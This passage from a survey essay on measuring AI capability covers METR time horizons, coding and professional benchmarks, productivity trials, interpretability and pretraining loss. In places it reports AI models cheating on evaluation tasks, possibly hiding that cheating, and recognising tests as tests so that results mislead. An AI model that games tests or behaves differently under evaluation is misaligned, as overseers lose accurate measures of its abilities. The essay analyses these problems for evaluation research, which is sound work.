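| Count them as failures | 10 of 20 | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 10 of 16 | 53 hours |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 | about 1,700 hours |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Leaving the tasks out assumes they are as hard as the others, but a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

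新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a sensational article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives estimates for Sol of 11.3 and 270 hours, with an interval from 5 to 11,400 hours. The lower estimate would put Sol about level with Opus 4.6, and the higher one would put it more than twenty times ahead.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. A model that hides its cheating well could still score higher than an equally capable one that cheats clumsily. METR also believes that prompt wording can influence how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from the testers' instructions.

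### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its current assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and also concluded that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than anything in the earlier set, while others are more open-ended and depend on judgement. METR kept its basic approach of rating difficulty by how long a task takes people. Some AI abilities continued to improve exponentially.

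The models did less well on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Models still improved on the design task. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The higher rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. The ratings separate models a year apart, but a scale this coarse could easily give two current leaders the same grade. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

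METR's difficulties arise partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive and slow. Suppose a task takes 100 hours and METR wants four people to attempt it. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has paid programmers in another study, timing the task costs $60,000, and timing 30 such tasks costs $1.8 million. Each attempt also takes two and a half weeks of full-time work. If the longest horizon doubles every four months and the best model can do 50-hour tasks when the timing begins, a newer model may be able to do 100-hour tasks before the test is ready.

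Open-ended tasks can be shorter, but an expert has to judge every attempt. Six attempts at each of 20 tasks produce 120 pieces of work per model. If each takes an hour to judge, comparing ten models takes 1,200 hours of judging, not counting any time spent checking the scores.

### From tests to useful work

Real work also tends to be messier than a test. METR acknowledges that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored much lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks did.

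Cognition, a coding company, built this kind of judgement into FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026. The benchmark grades AI-written changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would merge them. A change can pass every automatic test and still duplicate existing code or make the program harder to maintain. According to Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, the model scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is much higher, at 80.3%, but the two benchmarks set different tasks, and many of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are faulty.

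The best models pass FrontierCode only about half the time, so it still has room to distinguish between better models. But maintainers differ in what they accept. If a strict maintainer would merge 40% of a model's changes and a relaxed one 60%, the choice of maintainer shifts the score by 20 percentage points, which is more than most gaps between leading models.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it sets for its staff. Hong found that all six fell short, including the two that lead Epoch's index. The index can rank those two above other models, but only a trial like this can show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. The result shows less about how the six compare, because a model that needs one small correction and a model that produces nonsense are both below the standard.

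The verdict also applies to only one employer. Epoch's staff specialise in research on AI, so a model could fall short of their standard and still outperform the median skilled adult at most other work. To show that a system is below Competent AGI, testers would have to find similar failures across many occupations and compare the system with typical workers in each.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields. Its benchmark has 206 tasks, prepared with 14 specialist companies, in 11 areas including law, chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering.

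The 206 tasks are spread over 11 areas, so each area has only about 19. If tasks were graded pass or fail and two models each passed about half, the standard error of the gap between them in one area would be about 16 percentage points. One model would need to lead by more than 30 points in law, for example, for a tester to be confident that it was better there. Kan and colleagues also chose areas where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out government and real estate for that reason. This suits a buyer of expensive models, but it makes the total score a poor measure of generality.

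AI models may perform much worse on real work than on tests. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by OpenAI employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

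Part of this gap may come from the estimates. Naam compares the companies' figures with horizons that forecasters extrapolated from the Epoch index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rough conversion from the time of the index's launch, when five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, so by this rule its 50% horizon would be

$$2^{24/5}\approx 28$$

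times as long, or about 100 hours. No METR measurement can confirm a figure so far above 16 hours. If the relationship between points and hours has changed since the launch, the extrapolation could be wrong by a large factor before anyone compares it with real work.

The hours may not be comparable either. METR counts the time of people who are new to a project. If OpenAI and Google count the time of experienced staff, who get more done in an hour, the internal horizons will look shorter. This is unlikely to explain a factor of 33 on its own. The rest of the difference probably reflects things that tests leave out, such as unclear goals and unwritten knowledge.

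A gap of this kind affects how models rank against each other less than it affects estimates of each model's capability level. If every model's horizon is 30 times shorter at work than in tests, the best model in the tests is still the best at work. But a 100-hour horizon in tests would shrink to about three hours at work, so relying on the tests alone would greatly overstate how close a system is to replacing a skilled worker.

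### How much faster people work

Another way to measure an AI system's usefulness is to give it to people and see how much more they get done. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a larger study that began in August 2025. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Participants who ran several AI agents at once couldn't reliably record how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

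The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI makes half of all developers twice as fast and the other half only 10% faster. If everyone in the first group refuses to take part, the study will find a speed-up of 10%.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that randomly assigned every participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

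With this design, nobody has to work without AI, and random assignment stops the better programmers from choosing the better model. The result is also easier to interpret than a difference in benchmark scores, because it measures the newer model's value in hours saved.

However, the speed-up applies only at one level of performance, and it can look larger than the difference in results. Suppose people with the older model cut the program's running time from 60 minutes to 30 after 4.4 hours of work, and to 27 after eight hours. People with the newer model reach 27 minutes after 4.4 hours. The second group reaches 27 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but after 4.4 hours its program takes only three minutes less to run than the first group's.

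Differences between people limit how small a gap such a trial can detect. ErnestScribbler's figures suggest that skilled people typically differ in speed by a factor of about 2.3. With that variation, a trial needs roughly 16 people per model to distinguish a 1.8-fold speed-up from none, and about 170 per model for a 1.2-fold speed-up. At eight hours per person, the larger trial takes about 2,700 hours of work and covers only one task. Testers need fewer people if each person works with both models on similar tasks, but people may then get faster through practice.

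These trials have no built-in human ceiling, because a better system can keep raising what a person achieves with it even after the system is more capable than the person, as long as the task leaves room for improvement. A variation would compare people using a system with the same system working alone. If the people made no difference, the system would meet the stricter definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues set aside, but only on that one task and with a small group. A company could run this comparison on an ordinary research task with a few employees, but it would have to repeat it with much larger groups and in many other fields to learn much about superintelligence.

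## Inspection of architecture, internals and training

Trials on real work are expensive, and each one covers only the jobs in it. Testers could save much of that effort if they could infer what a system can do from its design, internal activity or training. Such a structural measure adds to benchmarks only if it predicts performance that benchmark scores miss. If researchers set the measure's scale by fitting it to benchmark scores, it inherits the faults of those scores.

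### Counting components

Subasioglu and Subasioglu set a system's level by counting how many of their five architectural components it has. They rated four kinds of system: a frontier language model trained to reason, a robotics model that turns images and instructions into movements, and two older designs from cognitive science, Soar and LIDA. Soar chooses each action by applying rules to the contents of a working memory. LIDA treats attention as a competition between many small processes, and its creators have implemented only part of it.

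| Component | Requirement | Language model | Robotics model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: embodied sensory fusion | a shared representation of at least two kinds of input, one of them learned through the system's own actions | no | yes | partial | partial |
| C2: core directives | lasting needs from which the system derives its own goals | no | no | no | partial |
| C3: dynamic schemata | organised knowledge that the system can revise piece by piece without retraining | no | no | yes | yes |
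| C4: multi-expert architecture | specialised parts that influence each other in both directions | partial | partial | yes | yes |
| C5: orchestration layer | an executive that monitors and corrects the system's own thinking | partial | no | yes | yes |
| *Level* | | *1 at most* | *1 to 2* | *3* | *3* |

Soar gets its mark for orchestration because, when its rules don't determine an action, it treats the choice as a separate problem, works on it, and stores the result as a new rule that applies automatically the next time. "Partial" means that published descriptions left the question open. Subasioglu and Subasioglu did not test any of the systems themselves.

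Two rules limit which components can count together. An orchestration layer needs knowledge to draw on and specialists to direct, so C5 counts only if C3 and C4 are present. Specialists need something to work with, so C4 counts only if C1 or C3 is present. These rules allow 18 of the 32 possible combinations. For example, a text-only agent with its own motivation and an updatable store of knowledge would have C2 and C3 and reach level 2.

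The ratings in the table don't quite follow the rules. The language model has some claim to only C4 and C5, and both depend on components it lacks, so strictly it is at level 0. The robotics model's upper figure of 2 counts its partial mark for C4. Counting partial marks for the older designs too would give Soar a range of 3 to 4 and LIDA a range of 3 to 5, so a partly built system might already be at the top of the scale.

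The order of the four systems is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the levels to measure ability. Language models prove theorems and write large programs, and Soar and LIDA can do neither. Subasioglu and Subasioglu agree that the modern systems are incomparably more capable. They reply that their levels don't rank systems by capability, and that the mismatch supports their main point that greater capability no longer goes with a more complete architecture.

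That reply is consistent with a definition of intelligence by structure, but it means that the levels can't replace a test of performance. A laboratory that used them to choose a system for proving a theorem would choose Soar. The levels also can't represent superhuman ability. The five components come from human cognition, so an ordinary adult presumably has all of them, and a superintelligence could have no more than five. The steps below the top level are also unequal. Subasioglu and Subasioglu say that a level 4 system without C1 is not four fifths of the way to true intelligence, because the other components can't make up for its lack of contact with the world.

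A checklist may still predict particular failures. The missing C3 suggests that a language model will have trouble keeping what it learns, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues. But that was a behavioural test, so the checklist did not reveal a failure that the benchmark had missed. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also overstate the claim behind the missing C3. They write that nobody can remove a single fact from a language model without retraining it, but ROME, a method published in 2022, changes individual facts directly in a model's weights. Such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, which supports a weaker version of their claim.

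### Structural criteria that rely on behaviour

To check whether a system has one of the five components, an assessor mostly has to watch what it does. A system with C5 should notice and correct its own errors unprompted, and one with C2 should keep exploring without reward. Subasioglu and Subasioglu concede that this is awkward for a paper that criticises behavioural tests. They argue that some behaviour is possible only with a certain structure, while a high benchmark score is compatible with almost any structure. For example, they argue that a system could revise one piece of its knowledge without retraining only if that knowledge had separate, addressable parts.

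Shieber's storage bound shows that a long conversation rules out a giant lookup table, because Shieber could calculate how much the table would have to hold. No such calculation supports the five components. For example, a language model connected to a searchable file of notes can replace one note and answer differently from then on. Subasioglu and Subasioglu deny that this satisfies C3, because the new note changes what information is available to the model but not how its knowledge is organised. If they are right, an assessor who saw only the answers would wrongly credit the system with C3.

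Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts this limit. He proposes twelve requirements and a test for each. The system receives a stream of meaningless ten-bit signals and has to predict the next one, so knowledge from earlier training is of little use. Learning time is the number of steps before the first perfect pass, so a system that first reproduces a seven-signal sequence without error on its fourth pass has a learning time of 21. Failing any one test is meant to rule out general intelligence, but passing all twelve proves little, because the tests are public and a programmer could build a system around them. One requirement is that the system start without knowledge of its environment. Šprogar admits that no test can verify this, because comparing fresh copies of a system can't reveal knowledge they all share.

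Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to identify 23 constraints, after merging overlaps in an initial 30. He examines six in depth and calls the other 17 candidates. He requires each constraint to be necessary for any general intelligence, not just the human kind, which is hard to establish when humans are the only example. He derives five predictions from his list and ties each to a named family of benchmarks, so benchmark scores will be the evidence for or against his structural theory.

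A more formal approach compares whole designs without listing requirements. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) describes an architecture mathematically by how its parts connect and how it can organise knowledge. One of its examples is a doctor who always observes, decides, treats and evaluates, but whose knowledge of diseases grows from case to case. The framework could show exactly how two designs differ, but the paper leaves measuring the performance of actual agents to later work. The example also shows why a design is weak evidence of ability, since a first-year trainee and a consultant follow the same four steps.

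### Features that change behaviour

Most of what matters in a trained neural network is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no designer decided where each function should go. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to identify those functions. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. For example, a feature might be active whenever a text or picture concerns a certain bridge.

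In response to these findings, Subasioglu and Subasioglu stopped requiring a distinct module for each component. Sparse autoencoders do find specialised features in large models, including abstract ones that respond to both text and images, but each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. They now count a component as present if altering the features behind it changes the behaviour it is supposed to produce. A researcher could use this criterion to test for an orchestration layer.

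1. Find features that are active when the model corrects a mistake in its own reasoning.
2. Switch them off (*ablation*) and check whether the corrections stop while the rest of the model's work stays the same.
3. Strengthen them (*steering*) and check whether the model questions its answers more often.

Switching off features to see whether a model stops correcting its mistakes gives much better evidence than a description of its architecture, because it can show that the features affect behaviour. The experiment can still miss a real self-correction mechanism or wrongly identify one. If a model has two mechanisms for catching mistakes, switching off one may change nothing. If the features also help with ordinary reading, switching them off may stop the corrections only because the model no longer understands the question. And since the result is a change in behaviour, the researcher still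 needs a good test of self-correction.

### Telling a procedure from memorised answers

Inspection has its clearest advantage over a benchmark when a score mixes memorised answers with real ability. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, separated the two in a small network trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but failed on the rest, which means it had memorised the training pairs. Thousands of training steps later, it rather suddenly began to answer the other pairs correctly.

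By examining the weights and internal activity, the researchers found the procedure the network had learned.

1. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It does this for only a few values of $k$.
2. It combines the angles of the two numbers, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.
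4. It adds up the results for the different values of $k$, which makes the correct answer stand out from those close to it.

Knowing this, they went back through the training and removed only the part of the computation that used these angles. Early on, this made little difference to the network's answers on the training pairs, because it had memorised them. Later, removing that part did more and more damage, although the intact network's scores on both training pairs and new pairs had hardly changed. The general procedure was therefore forming well before it was visible in any score.

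Here a structural measure predicted performance that a benchmark missed. The measure also works on the training questions, so in principle it could help with a benchmark whose questions have leaked. A complete explanation also covers every case, including those outside a test's sample, so someone who knows that the network adds angles has good reason to expect correct answers to pairs that nobody has tried.

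Nanda and colleagues could define the measure only after they had understood the finished network, and they confirmed it against ordinary accuracy on unseen pairs. A tester with some unseen pairs would have noticed the memorisation from the start, without inspecting the network's internals.

Larger models are much harder to explain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, another computes that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. The last-digit features were also active in texts that never mention addition, such as a citation whose year the model could calculate from the journal's volume number, which is evidence of a general procedure. However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a full explanation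 of two-digit addition would not explain how a model proves a new theorem.

Even a good explanation of one skill isn't enough to determine a system's capability level. A median human and a superhuman system may both have a general procedure for addition. To compare them, a researcher would have to explain a representative set of their skills and work out how far each one extends. Benchmarks also require a representative sample, but explaining a skill takes far more work than testing it.

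### Quality from weights alone

A cheaper kind of inspection uses statistics of the weights without asking what they do. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data*, applied it to hundreds of published models. The weights of each layer form a matrix $W$, and the matrix $W^{T}W$ has a set of characteristic numbers, its eigenvalues. In a well-trained layer a few of these are very large, and the frequency of large values falls off roughly as

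$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the eigenvalue. A smaller $\alpha$ means a longer tail of large values, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the layer has picked up more structure from its training data. Within a series of models of the same design, measures based on $\alpha$ tracked the reported accuracy well. They also distinguished well-trained models from poorly trained ones, which simpler measures of the size of the weights often could not.

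This could help someone who has a model's weights but no suitable test data. But Martin and colleagues judged the measures by how well they matched published test accuracy, so a match is evidence that weights can replace a benchmark, not that they reveal more than a benchmark does. The scale has no human reference point, and the same value of $\alpha$ can mean different things in different model designs. The method needs the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

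### Integrated information

Subasioglu and Subasioglu leave a sixth property, interconnectedness, out of their five components. They consider it essential but can't measure it. The obvious candidate for measuring it is Phi (Φ), from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness. Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's parts determine together beyond what they determine separately. To calculate it, a researcher has to divide the system in every possible way and find the division that loses the least information.

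Φ is impossible to compute for large systems because there are too many ways to divide them. A system of $n$ parts can be split in two in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, which is 524,287 for 20 parts and about $10^{90}$ for 300. Language models have billions of weights. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reject Φ for this reason, and because its application to artificial systems is disputed. They add that any measure of how well a system's modules work together would be circular if researchers had identified the modules by how they work together. In the brain, researchers can instead identify the parts by their anatomy.

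Φ wouldn't measure capability even if computers were fast enough to calculate it. According to integrated information theory, a network without feedback loops has a Φ of zero. But a programmer can unroll a network with loops that runs for a fixed number of steps into a longer one without loops that gives exactly the same outputs. The two networks would get the same score on every benchmark but differ in Φ.

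### Training compute

The simplest fact about a model's training is how much calculation it took. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about $4.5\times10^{25}$ operations. That is above the $10^{25}$ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs extra oversight. Developers know this number before training begins, so a compute threshold can apply before there is anything to test.

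Compute measures the effort put into training, however, and a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations on random letters would be useless. Training also becomes more efficient each year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a model trained exactly at the threshold three years from now will be as capable as one trained today with eight times as much compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who considers pretraining loss much better than compute for setting limits because efficiency gains account for so much of recent progress.

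### Loss as a scale without a human ceiling

Language models learn in two main stages. In *pretraining* they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In *post-training*, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, they learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the loss is

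$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a loss $L$ of 1.03 on them. The loss is also called *log-perplexity*. Perplexity is $e^L$, here 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. The loss is strictly a behavioural score, since it depends only on the model's predictions, but it describes a stage of training that users never see.

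In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should adopt loss as a shared measure because most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Loss is one version of the compression test that Genewein and colleagues suggest for superintelligence, so it is not capped at human performance and its lower limit is unknown.

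OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

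Loss can rank models very finely because each token serves as a separate test item. Suppose a test text has a million tokens and the loss per token has a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of a model's average loss is then 0.002, so a tester could easily separate two models that differ by 0.02. Averages on real text are less precise because neighbouring tokens are related, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its set of unseen code is small.

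Comparing loss between companies' models is harder. One model might split a line of code into 10 tokens and another into 8. If both have a total loss of 8 on the line, the first averages 0.8 per token and the second 1.0, although they predict the line equally well. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. But OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and testers can't correct for the difference in text.

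### Abilities that appear after pretraining

Anthropic responded in December 2026 with its own loss curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that loss does not reflect anything the model learns through reinforcement learning. The figures below come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), published by the Japanese news site oaoage. AECI is a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, the same as on Epoch's index.

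| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on Epoch's index. At its recent pace, the best score on the index takes about a year to rise that much. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is only third in capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have almost the same loss, while their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

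o1 differs from GPT-4o largely because reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length before answering. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Loss is therefore a poor way to rank finished systems that have had different amounts of post-training, as almost any two leading models from different companies have.

Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit on development. A developer could change the measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently, and a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Loss also penalises some harmless quirks severely. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains a Z, however capable it is otherwise.

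### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

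The sevenfold figure depends on how one interprets the slow years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they were released almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the company tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied all its accumulated research at once in a model known as Spud, around March 2026. On this account, much of the jump made up for the earlier lack of progress in pretraining.

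As a rough calculation, the slower rate gives a fall of about 0.07 over the 39 months before February 2026, and nine months at the faster rate gives another 0.12. The average over the four years is 0.047 a year, about twice the earlier rate, which would still be an acceleration. But a forecaster who extended the faster rate of 0.156 a year would expect progress more than three times as fast as one who extended the average.

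Part of the jump could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord has also objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov's results count against this objection, at least for open models, because those models' losses on web text, code and other material rose and fell together.

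Benchmark scales did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note which suggests that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the models of 2024 and 2025 gained mainly by making better use of long reasoning, their benchmark scores would have risen while their loss stood still. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Until someone confirms it, a tester who sees loss and the Epoch index diverge cannot tell which tracks capability more closely.

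### Loss checked against benchmarks

Ivanov tested the connection between loss and capability on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model (the model before post-training) on text written after all of them had finished training, and used the loss and release date to predict the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

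Among models with equal loss, later releases still scored higher on the index, by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, especially if a limit on loss made companies concentrate on post-training.

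This is the best evidence that loss tracks capability, but it measures capability with benchmarks. The Epoch index combines benchmark scores, so a loss that predicted it perfectly would contain the same information and be harder to game by memorising questions, but it could not reveal an ability that every benchmark in the index misses. The 90% figure also doesn't show how well loss separates models of similar strength, because the 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion weights.

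Equal drops in loss don't mean equal gains in ability either. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. In an invented example, 99% of the tokens in a program are routine, such as brackets and repeated names, and 1% are the decisions that make the program work. One model raises its average probability on the routine tokens from 97% to 98.5%, which lowers its loss by about 0.015. Another raises its probability on the decisions from 10% to 50%, which lowers its loss by about 0.016. The second model has improved far more at programming, although the two drops in loss are almost the same.

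Human performance can't be used to set the loss at which a model reaches AGI or ASI. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, the whole range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is superhuman, so in practice the threshold has to be set by testing what models can do.

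Loss would be more useful if developers could use it to forecast results on those tests. So far they have matched abilities to losses only after training. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does forecast "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI would reach from 0.76 in about five or six months at the 2026 rate. But the term is too vague for the forecast to be proved wrong. A developer could make such a forecast testable by publishing, before training the model, a list of tasks that current models can't do and that it expects the new one to complete.

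## What benchmarks can still do for deployment and validation

Even when no measure can place a model on the scale from AGI to ASI, its developer has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. These decisions usually depend on whether the model has a particular dangerous ability. Tests are much better at showing that a model has such an ability than that it lacks it.

For example, GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), during expert-led tests it found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working programs to exploit them. The model would still have shown this ability even if it failed other tests.

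A failure is harder to interpret. It counts against an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let $s$ be the chance that a model with the ability passes, and $f$ the chance that one without it does. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

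The table starts from a probability of 30% and uses invented pass rates.

| Test | Passes with the ability | Passes without it | Probability of ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, model at its best | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Hard test, poor tools or refusals | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Easy test | 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% |

A pass on the hard test is convincing evidence of the ability even if the testers prepared the model badly. But if they did, there is a one-in-five chance that a model that fails has the ability. A failure on the easy test could still rule the ability out, but models almost never fail it, and a pass barely changes the probability that a model has it.

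Refusals are a common cause of misleading failures. A model that declines to answer a question about dangerous biology gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release), where refusals lowered the scores, testers used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, though even this version occasionally refused. Models can also recognise many tests as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues, about Claude Mythos 5.2, that developers may not know how much this changes a model's behaviour. This uncertainty makes a reassuring result weaker evidence about ordinary use.

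### A threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lists dangerous abilities and calls for stronger safeguards once a model has them. All three policies cover AI that speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises Anthropic's current threshold, which appears first in the table.

| Policy | Condition |
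|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | AI capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| The same framework, "Critical" | the model is a superhuman research scientist, or AI delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
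| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), lower level | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| The same framework, higher level | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Testers have to find tasks that can stand in for these conditions, since none of them is a benchmark score. This is fairly easy while models are weak. A model that can't finish a difficult two-day programming task surely can't replace a research team, so its failure rules out full automation. Once models can complete the task, testers learn little from it, because replacing a research team takes much more than completing one such task.

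METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded in June that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR also based this judgement on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

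METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Esposito and Zhang's economic model suggests why such tasks are scarce. They argue that a test's maker receives only part of its value to society, so it invests too little in keeping the test valid. A task that shows a model is safe to release benefits everyone who might have been harmed, but few of them pay for it.

Anthropic soon had the same problem. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate. Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but with less confidence than before.

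METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Using many benchmarks adds little evidence if a model without the dangerous ability would pass all of them.

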